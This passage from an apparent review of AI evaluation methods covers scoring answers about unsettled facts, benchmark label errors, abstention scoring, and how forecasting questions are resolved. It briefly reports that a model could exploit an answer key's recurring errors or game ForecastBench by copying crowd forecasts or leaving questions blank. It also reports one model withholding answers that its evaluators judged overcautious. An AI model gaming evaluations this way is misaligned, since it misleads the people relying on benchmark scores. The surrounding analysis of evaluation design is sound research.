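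A similar check works for squared errors on numerical questions. If a reference value moves by *δ*, the difference between two systems' squared errors moves by 2*δ* times the distance between their answers. Suppose there are 50 questions, the two answers differ by 0.4 points on each, and no reference will move by more than 0.5 points. The total difference can then change by at most 50 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20, so the revisions can't reverse a lead larger than 20. This holds whether or not the revisions are biased or related to the answers.

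When many reference answers are wrong, the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) studied BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn ordinary questions into database queries. They checked 200 reference queries by hand and found 34% wrong, and their software estimated an error rate of 37% for the whole development set. At that rate, in the worst case, where every error favours the same system, only a lead of more than 74 percentage points would be safe. They instead simulated the effect of errors at the estimated rate and found that differences of up to 5.09 points were unreliable, which still left the top system indistinguishable from the next 20.

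Simulations of this kind assume that the errors are roughly random. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of how safely language models behave in different countries, ran 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, based on how often its judges had disagreed. The models' rankings stayed similar, with average correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out systematic bias. A model that has learned the answer key's recurring errors would keep its unfair advantage in nearly every simulation.

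Correcting reference answers has changed some rankings much more than others. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that image-recognition models often get wrong. Accepting additional correct labels raised the best model's accuracy on one half of the set from 62.5% to 70.5%. But when the corrected labels were used with a stricter scoring method, the top ten models moved by no more than two places. In an earlier audit of database benchmarks, cited by Zhou and colleagues, corrections moved systems by up to nine places. An evaluator cannot infer from a large change in accuracy that the ranking has changed much, or from a stable ranking that the scores were right.

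A lead that is safe from label changes may still be due to the choice of questions. In the example with 500 questions, suppose A alone was right on 71 and B alone on 50. If the systems were equally good, the difference between these counts would have a standard error of about √121 = 11, so a lead of 21 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that this uncertainty is common on public leaderboards. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, 19 of 81 models were in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the questions, even assuming every label was correct.

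## What should a model be credited for saying before the facts are settled?

Suppose a dam bursts on a Monday. Police count 12 deaths by that evening and 15 by Tuesday evening, with six people still missing. On Tuesday night, someone asks a chatbot how many people the flood killed. Ninety days later, the official toll is 19.

The chatbot could give a bare figure, a figure with a date and a source, a range or a probability, or it could answer that nobody knows the final toll yet. Exact-match marking accepts an answer only if its figure equals the one in the key. The table compares it with a rule that also gives credit for dates and ranges:

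| Answer on Tuesday night | Exact match, key 15 (Tuesday's toll) | Exact match, key 19 (toll after 90 days) | Rule that credits dates and ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15" | right | wrong | part credit: correct count, no date |
| "15 as of Tuesday evening, according to police" | right | wrong | right |
| "Between 15 and 21, with 80% confidence" | wrong | wrong | credit, because the range contains 19 |
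| "An 80% chance that the final toll will exceed 15" | wrong | wrong | credit that depends on the probability |
| "The final toll is not yet known" | wrong | wrong | right on Tuesday, wrong after 90 days |
| "19" | wrong | right | credit only as a prediction |

With 19 in the key, a careful report of the police count scores nothing, while a lucky guess gets full marks.

Real marking instructions are a little more flexible. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions used for three benchmarks of changing facts. For FreshQA, a number has to be exact unless the reference answer is approximate or a range. For SealQA, a hedged answer is acceptable if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, while "I don't know" counts as "not attempted" and earns no credit. For InfoDeepSeek,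 a response that only recommends looking for more information is wrong.

All three benchmarks also tell the model to reply with "only the final answer", which discourages it from adding a date or a source. The FreshQA and SealQA prompts give a year and ask for the state of the world in that year. A year is precise enough for most questions about who holds an office, but not for a death toll that changes from one day to the next.

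The evaluator can compare a dated figure with the official value on that date, but should also require the model to give the latest value available. Otherwise "no deaths as of last Sunday" would always be right. A range needs a penalty for width, because "between 0 and 1,000" also contains the toll. If the toll is 19, the interval score used for disease forecasts gives an 80% range of 15 to 21 a penalty of 6 points and one of 0 to 1,000 a penalty of 1,000. A range of 15 to 17 gets 22 points, 2 for its width and 20 for missing the toll by two. If the model states a probability, the evaluator can grade it with a proper scoring rule. To grade "not yet known", the evaluator has to record when the toll became settled.

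The most useful reply would combine several of these forms by saying that police had reported 15 deaths as of Tuesday evening and that six people were missing, so the final toll could reach 21. An evaluator can check each part separately. Exact matching gives this reply no more credit than "15", and a strict grader might reject it for containing a second number.

Most news benchmarks do not test what a model says before the facts are settled. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on same-day news with multiple-choice questions, and the chatbots averaged 88.1%. Zhang and colleagues avoid facts that are likely to change.

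### Crediting "ambiguous" before the evidence arrives

One benchmark, *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), does give models credit for recognising that the evidence is insufficient. It tests whether they can detect fake news while a story is developing. It covers 737 events from the world section of Google News in November 2025, with 25,064 search results about them, roughly 34 per event. OpenAI's o4-mini used the results to write 4,392 claims, of which 1,468 were meant to be true, 1,451 false and 1,473 impossible to verify.

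In one event, three Chinese astronauts were stranded on their space station after debris damaged their return capsule. The true claim was that China was preparing to launch an empty replacement spacecraft on 25 November. The false claim was that a leaked bulletin said the crew had used more than 65% of their emergency oxygen. The unverifiable claim was that China had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to coincide with prime-time television news.

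A model receives a claim, a short description of the people and organisations in it, and the evidence published up to a cut-off date. The cut-off is three days before the event's headline date, on that date, or three days after it. The model answers "real", "fake" or "ambiguous".

Xu and colleagues mark the answers in two modes. In classification mode, the key holds the eventual verdict on each claim, whatever the model has seen. In inference mode, the key holds the verdict that the evidence supports so far, so a true claim counts as ambiguous until something confirms it. Human reviewers set these labels for each cut-off:

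| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| Headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

In LiveFact, o4-mini wrote 1,473 claims to be unverifiable, so they are meant to stay ambiguous. Of the 2,919 claims meant to be true or false, 76% were still undecided three days before the headline, 4% on the headline date and 0.5% three days later. LiveFact therefore mostly tests whether models detect that an event has not been reported yet. It contains few cases like the flood, where reports exist but the facts in them are still changing.

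The table shows the accuracy in inference mode of seven of the 18 models, and of a system that always answers "ambiguous":

| System | Three days before | Headline date | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 66.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.2% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82.8% | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
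| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |

Before the event, the system that always answers "ambiguous" beats all 18 models. Xu and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they also report a macro-F1 score. For each label, this score combines how often a model was right when it used the label with the share of claims deserving that label that it found. The score then averages the results for the three labels with equal weight. GPT-5.2 has the highest macro-F1 of the models before the event, at 64.2%, while always answering "ambiguous" would score about 30%.

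Xu and colleagues also subtract each model's accuracy in classification mode from its accuracy in inference mode, with both measured on only the earliest evidence. They interpret a large difference as awareness of uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest difference, 38 points, but a model that always answered "ambiguous" would score 51. Since Llama 3.1 8B was right only half the time after the evidence had arrived, its large difference is weak evidence of good judgement.

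The overall ranking also depends on how much credit models get for early caution. LiveFact's headline score averages accuracy and macro-F1 over both modes and all three cut-offs. Qwen3 235B ranks first with 72.4%, and GPT-5.2 ranks fourth with 71.5%. Two of the twelve scores in this average reward a model for matching the eventual verdict three days before the headline, which Xu and colleagues describe as guessing. Without those two scores, Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.2 tie for first at 76.8%. In inference mode alone, GPT-5.2 leads by 76.0% to 74.0%.

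A second edition, with 4,222 claims from December 2025, gave similar results for eight open models. Qwen3 235B again came first overall, and before the event, always answering "ambiguous" would again have beaten every model.

### How reliable are LiveFact's labels?

A language model, o4-mini, wrote every claim, so each label depends partly on the instructions the model received. For false claims it had to invent details that the evidence did not support, while for ambiguous ones it could add details that nobody could check. The results can be very similar, so a reader of the news could not easily tell why the story about the astronauts' oxygen is "fake" while the one about the docking time is "ambiguous".

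The research team checked every claim in at least three rounds and discarded those on which its members could not agree. More than 90% passed. Most of the rejected claims were meant to be ambiguous, such as one that the UN secretary-general had paused for exactly 12 seconds during a meeting. Nobody outside the team reviewed the labels.

GPT-5.2's mistakes show why the boundary matters. Of the 1,390 claims that the key labelled fake on the headline date, the model called only three real. It called 147 ambiguous and returned nothing for 83. Xu and colleagues attribute the missing answers to safety filters and conclude that the model is too cautious.

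Some of that caution may be justified. One of the 147 claims was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded the release of exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 replied that the coverage did not clearly support this. Xu and colleagues count the answer as wrong because, they say, the evidence contradicts the claim. But the benchmark's evidence consists of page titles, source names and dates, and headlines can rarely rule out a private demand. The claim is invented, so "fake" is the right eventual verdict, but inference mode is supposed to reward answers that follow the evidence, and by that standard "ambiguous" is at least defensible.

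The three-day limit is a problem for facts that change later. Xu and colleagues chose it because news coverage usually peaks within two or three days, and a longer window mostly added repetition. But less coverage does not mean the facts are final. If LiveFact had included the flood, the claim that 15 people died could have been labelled "real" on Friday and become false when the toll reached 19. Classification mode treats its verdicts as permanent, and the procedure does not check them later. The labels are more reliable for whether an event happened than for how many people it affected.

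Xu and colleagues checked whether models were relying on memory instead of the evidence by replacing the names in the claims and evidence with invented ones. Three models' scores fell by between 1 and 7 points on average. Scores for copies of the same models trained on the benchmark's answers fell by about 14 or 15 points, so the check can detect a model that has memorised the answers.

### Finding the right page and still getting it wrong

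LiveFact gives models the evidence, but a chatbot usually has to find its own. In TREK, Hu and colleagues investigate which part of this process fails, using 144 questions about fast-changing facts from FreshQA, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA. GPT-5.4 did best of 13 models, answering 70.1% of the questions correctly with web search and 48.6% without it.

To trace a failure, the team first checks by hand that the reference answer and the mark are right. A program then runs two tests:

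1. **Search.** It checks whether the search results included the page with the answer, or another page with the same information. If not, a language model judges whether the search queries were reasonable. This separates a badly worded query from a search engine that missed the page.
2. **Reading.** The model answers again using only the correct pages. If it still fails, it has misinterpreted them. If it succeeds, it tries once more with the correct pages and the other search results together. Failure at this point means that the other pages distracted it.

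The program runs both tests on every failure, so it can attribute one wrong answer to two causes. Its diagnoses agreed closely with those of two human reviewers on 94 cases (Cohen's kappa 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Reading problems contributed to 88.9% of the 18 GPT-5.4 failures examined, while search problems contributed to 27.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1% of 26 failures. The exact shares are uncertain because the samples are small, but the gap between reading and search is too large to put down to chance. Most of the reading failures were distractions, meaning the model could answer from the correct pages alone but not when conflicting pages were present.

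The hand check also found mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys, and 86% of those mistakes came from changing facts. Usually the answer had changed since someone wrote the key. In other cases, the source page no longer supported the answer.

### Why the newest page is not always right

Hu and colleagues then looked at existing tests of conflicting evidence. In two of them, LongSeal and HoH, nearly all the misleading pages are older than the correct one, so a model can pass by choosing the newest page without working out which one answers the question.

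This shortcut would often fail for the flood. On Thursday, a website might republish Monday's article, which reported 12 deaths, under a new date. A new article might give the toll for a single village. Both would be newer than Tuesday's police report, but neither would give the right total.

For a harder test, Hu and colleagues gave models fixed sets of pages with up to 20 misleading ones. Some were outdated, and others were real pages about a slightly different question. The team also put new dates on old pages and made false pages by changing names or values in correct ones. Altered pages had obviously suspicious web addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info". The team hid these addresses in the hardest version of the test.

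| Pages given to the model | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With altered pages as well, addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by about six points, so a test that uses only outdated pages makes the task look much easier than it can be. Off-target pages lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by another nine points, but Qwen's by only two. Altered pages caused the largest losses, though ordinary search results may contain fewer of them.

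The models relied heavily on dates and addresses. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the addresses of correct and altered pages lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to assess each page before answering raised its score from 43.1% to 57.6% when addresses were visible. This slightly lowered its score on pages without alterations, so it is not a general solution.

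In the hardest version, an honest reader might sometimes answer that the sources conflict. Two people could identify the right answer to all 30 questions they checked, but Hu and colleagues accept that the altered pages may make other questions impossible to answer. The marking gives no credit for pointing out a conflict, so a model that does so scores no better than one that confidently repeats a fabricated figure.

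### The harm from outdated pages

In the earlier HoH benchmark, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) did distinguish uncertainty from error, giving one point for a right answer, zero for an expression of uncertainty and minus one for a wrong answer. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 and used language models to turn the changes into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer.

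In one experiment, models received the correct passage and one other. The second passage was either on a similar subject but without the answer, or an outdated version of the correct one:

| Second passage | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 89.1 | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| Outdated | 73.0 | 50.9 | 33.9 |

Each score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. An outdated passage lowered scores far more than an irrelevant one, even though the prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the latest information. The order of the passages also affected scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.9 with the newest first and 61.0 with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.8 with the newest first and 61.5 with the oldest first.

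Finding only outdated pages was worse than finding no relevant pages. The models often responded that they did not know when the search found neither current nor outdated information, but they tended to repeat the old answer confidently when it found only an outdated page. Accuracy alone would miss much of this difference because an admission of uncertainty and a wrong answer both count as failures.

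These models date from 2024, and newer ones seem better at ignoring old pages. In TREK, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell only six points when it was given a whole set of old pages, although the two tests use different questions and marking rules.

### Does credit for caution reward evasion?

A model that answers "not yet known" to everything is never wrong about an unsettled fact, but nobody would find it useful. In LiveFact, such a model would have had the highest accuracy before the event.

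Giving no credit for caution rewards guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) points out that many leading benchmarks give zero for declining to answer. A random guess on a question with four options earns 0.25 on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Ravikumar proposes counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and publishing how often each model abstains.

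Another approach is to penalise wrong answers. In the rule used by *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the evaluator chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1:

- a right answer earns 1 − τ;
- a wrong answer costs τ;
- an abstention earns 0.

If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − τ on average, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than τ. When τ is 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.25 on average by answering. The same model should answer under HoH's scoring, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

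However, models do not necessarily follow such a rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, using an equivalent rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues and stating the threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Abstention depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the threshold, so a high abstention rate is not evidence of good judgement.

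Without the extra line, all 12 scored worse at the 0.75 threshold than a system that always abstains. Moon reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' own test, which are larger, abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below constant abstention. A penalty for wrong answers therefore discourages guessing, but it can also give the top score to a system that never answers.

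The evaluator also needs to penalize unjustified abstention, which requires knowing whether an answer was available. Abstaining on ordinary trivia reflects only the model's own ignorance, but "not yet known" is a claim about the world when the event is still developing, and a dated answer key can check it. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) applies a similar principle to time-sensitive questions, treating "No Answer" as the correct response if a question is unanswerable and holding that the model should answer if it can.

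The marker has to distinguish several kinds of non-answer. The judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty and objections to the question as abstentions. For the flood, a model that had found nothing could honestly say "I don't know" on any day, but "nobody knows yet" would be false after the toll was settled. Ravikumar also separates uncertainty from refusals on safety grounds, and such refusals may explain GPT-5.2's blank answers in LiveFact. A blank can also be a technical fault. In LiveFact, gpt-oss-120b averaged 26% when Xu and colleagues cut its responses off at 128 tokens (word fragments) and 72% when they allowed 1,024.

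Partial answers are harder to classify, and Ravikumar does not settle how to do it. A response such as "15 so far, but the final toll is not yet known" is both an answer and an abstention. A single label would lose information, so it is better to mark the count and the statement about the final toll separately.

One way to penalise evasion is to ask the same question before and after the facts are settled, and give credit only if both answers are right. In LiveFact, the number of ambiguous claims fell by 2,209 between the first and last cut-offs. On claims that changed from "ambiguous" to "real" or "fake", a model would have to change its answer when the evidence arrived to get credit, so one that always answers "ambiguous" would get none, and neither would one that never does.

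## How are forecasting questions settled when the outcome is late, disputed or revised?

An evaluator needs a rule for when the facts count as settled in order to mark "not yet known" as right on one day and wrong on another. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets need such a rule for every question. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people state probabilities and are scored for accuracy. On a prediction market, they trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Traders can lose money if the wording of the rule leaves gaps.

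### What a resolution rule has to say

Take the question "Did US employers add at least 50,000 jobs in June 2025?" The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its first figure of 147,000 to 14,000 in August, so the answer was yes at the end of July and no a month later. A complete rule for this question has four parts:

| Part | Possible wording | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The seasonally adjusted total in the Bureau's monthly jobs report | Someone uses the unadjusted count or private payroll data |
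| Cut-off date | 31 July 2025 | Nobody knows when to settle the question |
| Revisions | Only the first published figure counts | The answer changes from yes to no in August |
| No publication | If no figure appears by the cut-off, the question stays open until 30 September and then lapses | Someone guesses the answer from other data |

The writer could instead choose the figure in force on 30 September, which makes the answer no. Forecasters need to know which figure will be used before they answer. Someone who expected a strong first report and a large downward revision would give a high probability under one rule and a low one under the other.

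Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. It gives question writers the template "the value of X on January 1, 2040, according to source Y". This specifies the source and the reference period, but a question about a figure that gets revised would also need a publication date. Some questions must resolve on a set day "according to the best available information". Under that rule, the jobs question would resolve to whichever version of the figure was current on the set day.

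Metaculus has two labels for questions that get neither a yes nor a no, and it doesn't score questions with either label. A question is "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict or the available sources don't contain the answer. It is "Annulled" if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question was false. For example, a question about what a candidate will do after winning is annulled if the candidate loses.

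Prediction markets have to pay someone, so they need a procedure for disputes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes two. At Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, staff check the outcome against sources named in advance, such as official statistics, and a committee decides ambiguous cases. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands unless another person challenges it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. If it is challenged, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the answer, which takes another two to four days. About 1.5% of proposals are challenged.

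Under this timetable, markets tend to settle on first releases. If someone proposes an answer on the day of the jobs report, even a disputed market will normally settle within a week, long before the first revision. A market meant to use the revised figure has to delay settlement until that figure appears. Other contracts avoid the problem because they use figures that are rarely revised. One Kalshi contract pays if the S&P 500 share index "is above 6699.99" during a stated period, and share indices don't usually change after the day's trading ends.

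### How ForecastBench scores open questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a rolling benchmark that has to score forecasts long before all the outcomes are known. Every two weeks it releases 1,000 questions for language models, half of which combine two simpler questions. In its first round, in 2024, experienced human forecasters beat the best of 17 models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer systems, which can search for evidence, as competitive with expert forecasters.

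The questions come from two kinds of source. Market questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and ForecastBench adopts the platform's decision once it has one. Until then, it scores each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. Suppose system A gives an event 80% and system B gives it 60%, and the event eventually happens:

| When | Compared with | A's score | B's score |
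|---|---|---|---|
| First night | Crowd at 60% | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| A month later | Crowd at 85% | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| After settlement | Yes (100%) | 0.040 | 0.160 |

Lower scores are better, so B leads at first and A wins in the end. If the crowd's forecast *c* is the true probability, the provisional score ranks the systems correctly in expectation, because the expected final score is the provisional score plus *c*(1 − *c*), which is the same for every system. If the crowd is wrong, a system with a more accurate forecast is penalized until the crowd corrects its own. A system that copies the crowd gets an almost perfect provisional score as long as the crowd's forecast doesn't change. This is a practical concern because some of the models Karger and colleagues tested could see the crowd's forecast.

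The added *c*(1 − *c*) also makes scores from different stages hard to compare. When the crowd is at 60%, this term adds 0.24 to the expected score at settlement, so even a perfect forecaster appears to get worse. ForecastBench's leaderboard helps by letting readers separate resolved from unresolved questions.

Dataset questions are generated from sources such as the FRED economic database and ACLED, which records protests and armed conflict. For each question, a forecaster gives separate probabilities for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. These questions have no crowd forecasts to compare against, so scoring starts when the first date arrives.

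ForecastBench settles a question with the latest available data, and settles it again whenever the data change. One question, for example, is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's figure. If the database shows 100 protests in the first month and 112 in the later one, the answer is yes. But if late reports raise the first figure to 105 and the comparison uses it, the increase is only 6.7% and the answer becomes no. The squared error of an 80% forecast then rises from 0.04 to 0.64.

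The two procedures could give different answers about the same fact. If a platform settled the June 2025 jobs question on the first report, the market version would stay yes permanently, while a dataset version based on FRED would have changed to no in August. A model's score would then depend partly on which source the question came from.

ForecastBench also fills in forecasts that a model fails to submit. A missing dataset forecast counts as 50%, while a missing market forecast gets the crowd's forecast from the day forecasts were due. A model that is worse than the crowd could therefore improve its score by leaving market questions blank. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the market rule may be too generous, but they didn't want to give an advantage to teams that copied forecasts from the market websites.

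### Letting language models write and settle questions

Settling questions by hand is slow. In January 2026, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues reported using language models with web access to both write and settle questions (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). The models drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company analyses. Other models checked whether each question was clear, worthwhile and possible to settle automatically. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

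Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro settled the questions in January. They disagreed on 131 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave an additional verdict on those. An expert then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each, and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled.

Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling (1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% at Metaculus. That second interval includes 8%, so a sample of 100 is too small to show that the automated questions need annulling less often. Human forecasters reviewed another set of 149 questions and judged 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

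The system was especially poor at recognising questions that had no answer. It annulled five of the 1,499 questions, whereas a rate of 3.9% would mean about 58. Opus made all five annulments, and the Gemini copies alone would have made none. In one of the three cases the expert annulled, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. In the other two, the named source didn't publish the required figure.

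The models also differed in how they handled dates. One question asked whether the US transport department would list certain grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini settled it from the current page because the "last updated" date fell inside the period, although such a date doesn't show what the page contained earlier. Opus either found archived copies of the page from the period or concluded, depending on its instructions, that the answer could not be verified.

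Kota tested AI resolvers under harder conditions in May 2026. For each of 1,189 Kalshi questions, three language models received the same packet of up to ten web pages and had to answer yes or no. The best model agreed with Kalshi's decision on 82.4% of the questions, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this to 83.4%. Always answering no would have scored 59.0%. On the 21 economics questions, the vote agreed with Kalshi only 66.7% of the time.

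Voting helped so little because the models often made the same mistakes. For the contract on the S&P 500, all ten pages were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The index had passed 6,699.99, but all three models treated the lack of any report of this as evidence that it hadn't. The right response was that the pages didn't contain the answer, but the format didn't allow that response. By contrast, an AI resolver that UMA uses can return "Too Early".

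When the models debated their answers, accuracy was only 76.1%. The debate changed 45 right answers to wrong and 43 wrong answers to right, out of 3,567, so it explains little of the drop. Kota blames confident models for persuading others to abandon correct answers, but most of the loss must have occurred in the first-round answers, before the models saw each other's arguments.

### A resolver that may decline

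*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses a resolver with much stricter instructions. It tests whether models can ask useful questions. A model receives a long-term question from Polymarket and writes a shorter-term one, called a crux, whose answer should help predict the answer to the original. The score is higher the more the Polymarket price moves when the crux is settled.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 settles each crux by searching news articles. It is instructed to return "resolvable=false" if uncertain, which includes cases where data are missing, sources conflict, the wording is unclear, the evidence is only indirect or there is no reliable date. In a check of about 20 questions per model, the yes-or-no answers were 96.9% accurate. This is much higher than in Kota's test, but Kota's models could not decline to answer and had fewer pages to work with.

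A second model checks when each answer became certain. In an example from its instructions, the question is whether NASA will complete a rehearsal before 16 February. On 3 February, NASA calls off the first attempt and says the launch will move to March. The answer is now probably no, but the question stays open until the deadline because NASA could change its schedule again. A question can be settled as no before its deadline only if an event makes yes impossible, such as a candidate's elimination in a completed vote.

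Dai and colleagues give an unresolvable crux zero, the lowest possible score, and keep it in the average. Otherwise, a model could protect its score by writing vague questions. The share of resolvable cruxes ranged from 86.0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 95.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Dropping the unresolvable ones would have raised Llama's score by about 16% and Claude's by 5%.

In a sample of 50 unresolvable cruxes, half depended on data that were unavailable or not detailed enough. Another 32% concerned events that are hard to observe, and 18% had a timing problem, such as an official figure that came out after the deadline. A model that writes its own question can reasonably lose points for ignoring a publication schedule. Forecasters in an ordinary test answer questions that someone else wrote, so they should not be penalised if a question can't be settled.

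### The effect of dropping unsettled questions

Leaving out unsettled questions seems neutral because it affects every forecaster equally. But late and disputed questions are often harder, and some forecasters handle them better than others. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are settled on time and 20 are late. The table shows two systems' average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| System | 80 questions settled on time | 20 late questions | All 100 |
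|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.132 |

If the evaluator drops the late questions, both systems look better than they are and B beats A, which wins when all the questions are included. Sweden's 2026 election shows how dropping late questions can hide bad forecasts. An evaluator who dropped every question still open at the end of September would have removed the one about who would lead the next government. Forecasters who were nearly certain that the favourite, Magdalena Andersson, would become prime minister would have escaped a very bad score.

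In Kota's results, when the three models agreed and were highly confident, their answer was right 97.9% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the questions. On the rest, a majority vote was right only about 69% of the time. Kota suggests settling the first group automatically and having people settle the others. A benchmark that kept only the first group would measure forecasting on questions whose outcomes are easy to look up.

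Dropping every question without a unanimous answer would also change the mix of subjects. The models' answers differed on 29% of the economics questions and 24% of the politics questions, but on only 13% of the sports questions, so the remaining set would favour forecasters who are good at sports.

An even larger distortion arises when yes and no answers take different amounts of time. If a question asks whether something will happen by 31 December, a yes can be settled on the day it happens, while a no usually has to wait for the deadline. Suppose there are 100 such questions, 30 of the events will happen, and 15 have happened by the end of October. One forecaster gives every event 30% and another gives every event 90%:

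| Forecast for every question | Brier score on the 15 settled by October | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

In October the second forecaster looks almost perfect, because every question settled so far has resolved yes. The evaluator can avoid this bias by selecting questions by their deadline rather than by whether they already have an answer. Bosse and colleagues settled their whole set in January, after every deadline had passed. ForecastBench's dataset questions also avoid this bias, because a yes and a no would both become known on the same fixed date.

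Training data can have the same bias. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on ForecastBench questions released up to 15 February 2026, keeping only those settled before 1 March. This prevents hindsight leakage into their later tests, which use questions released from March onwards. But a market question released in mid-February had only two weeks to settle, so the newest training questions may include too many that quickly settled as yes. They don't report whether this affected the model's forecasts.

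Selection can also begin before anyone makes a forecast. Bosse and colleagues told their question writers to avoid topics for which "conclusive data will only be available much later". This makes automatic settlement more reliable but excludes many questions about death tolls and revised statistics. A good score on the remaining questions doesn't show that a system can forecast figures that take months to settle.

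### Annul, wait or score provisionally?

Annulment is quick and final, and it is fair when no forecast can be right or wrong, such as when a shutdown means that nobody collects the data. Annulment is a poor choice when the outcome is merely late, because of the selection effect. If the organisers can decide to annul a question after seeing the forecasts, they could protect a favoured forecaster from a bad result, even without meaning to. They therefore have to set the rule for annulment before the forecasts come in.

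Waiting keeps the late questions in the test, but the results may come too late to be useful. The models that answer ForecastBench's ten-year questions will be long obsolete by the time their forecasts can be scored. Even a few months' delay matters when new models appear every few months. Waiting also doesn't settle a question whose sources will never agree, so evaluators need to set a final date after which they annul any unsettled question.

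Provisional scores are available immediately and keep questions whose outcomes are late in the results. But they measure agreement with a stand-in for the outcome, either the crowd's forecast or an early official figure. The evaluator has to label them as provisional and replace them when the outcome is known. Anyone who cites a provisional score also needs to give its date, because the same forecasts may rank differently a month later.

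An evaluator can also calculate whether the open questions could still change the winner. Suppose system A gives an event 70% and system B gives it 60%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so A gains 0.07 on B. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.49 and 0.36, so A loses 0.13. With ten such questions still open, A can lose at most 1.3 points. If its lead on the settled questions is larger than that, the evaluator can already name A as the winner, provided no later revision changes the settled answers.

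## Do language models know which version of a figure they remember?

Even when a question specifies which version of a figure to give, a model that answers from memory may be unable to supply it. Its training text contains first releases, revised tables and histories written years later, often with nothing to show which version a number comes from. The model may then give a figure the agency never published.

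Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested this on Claude Sonnet 3.5, without web search, in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They asked the model for quarterly US figures on output growth, inflation, unemployment and industrial production growth, going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

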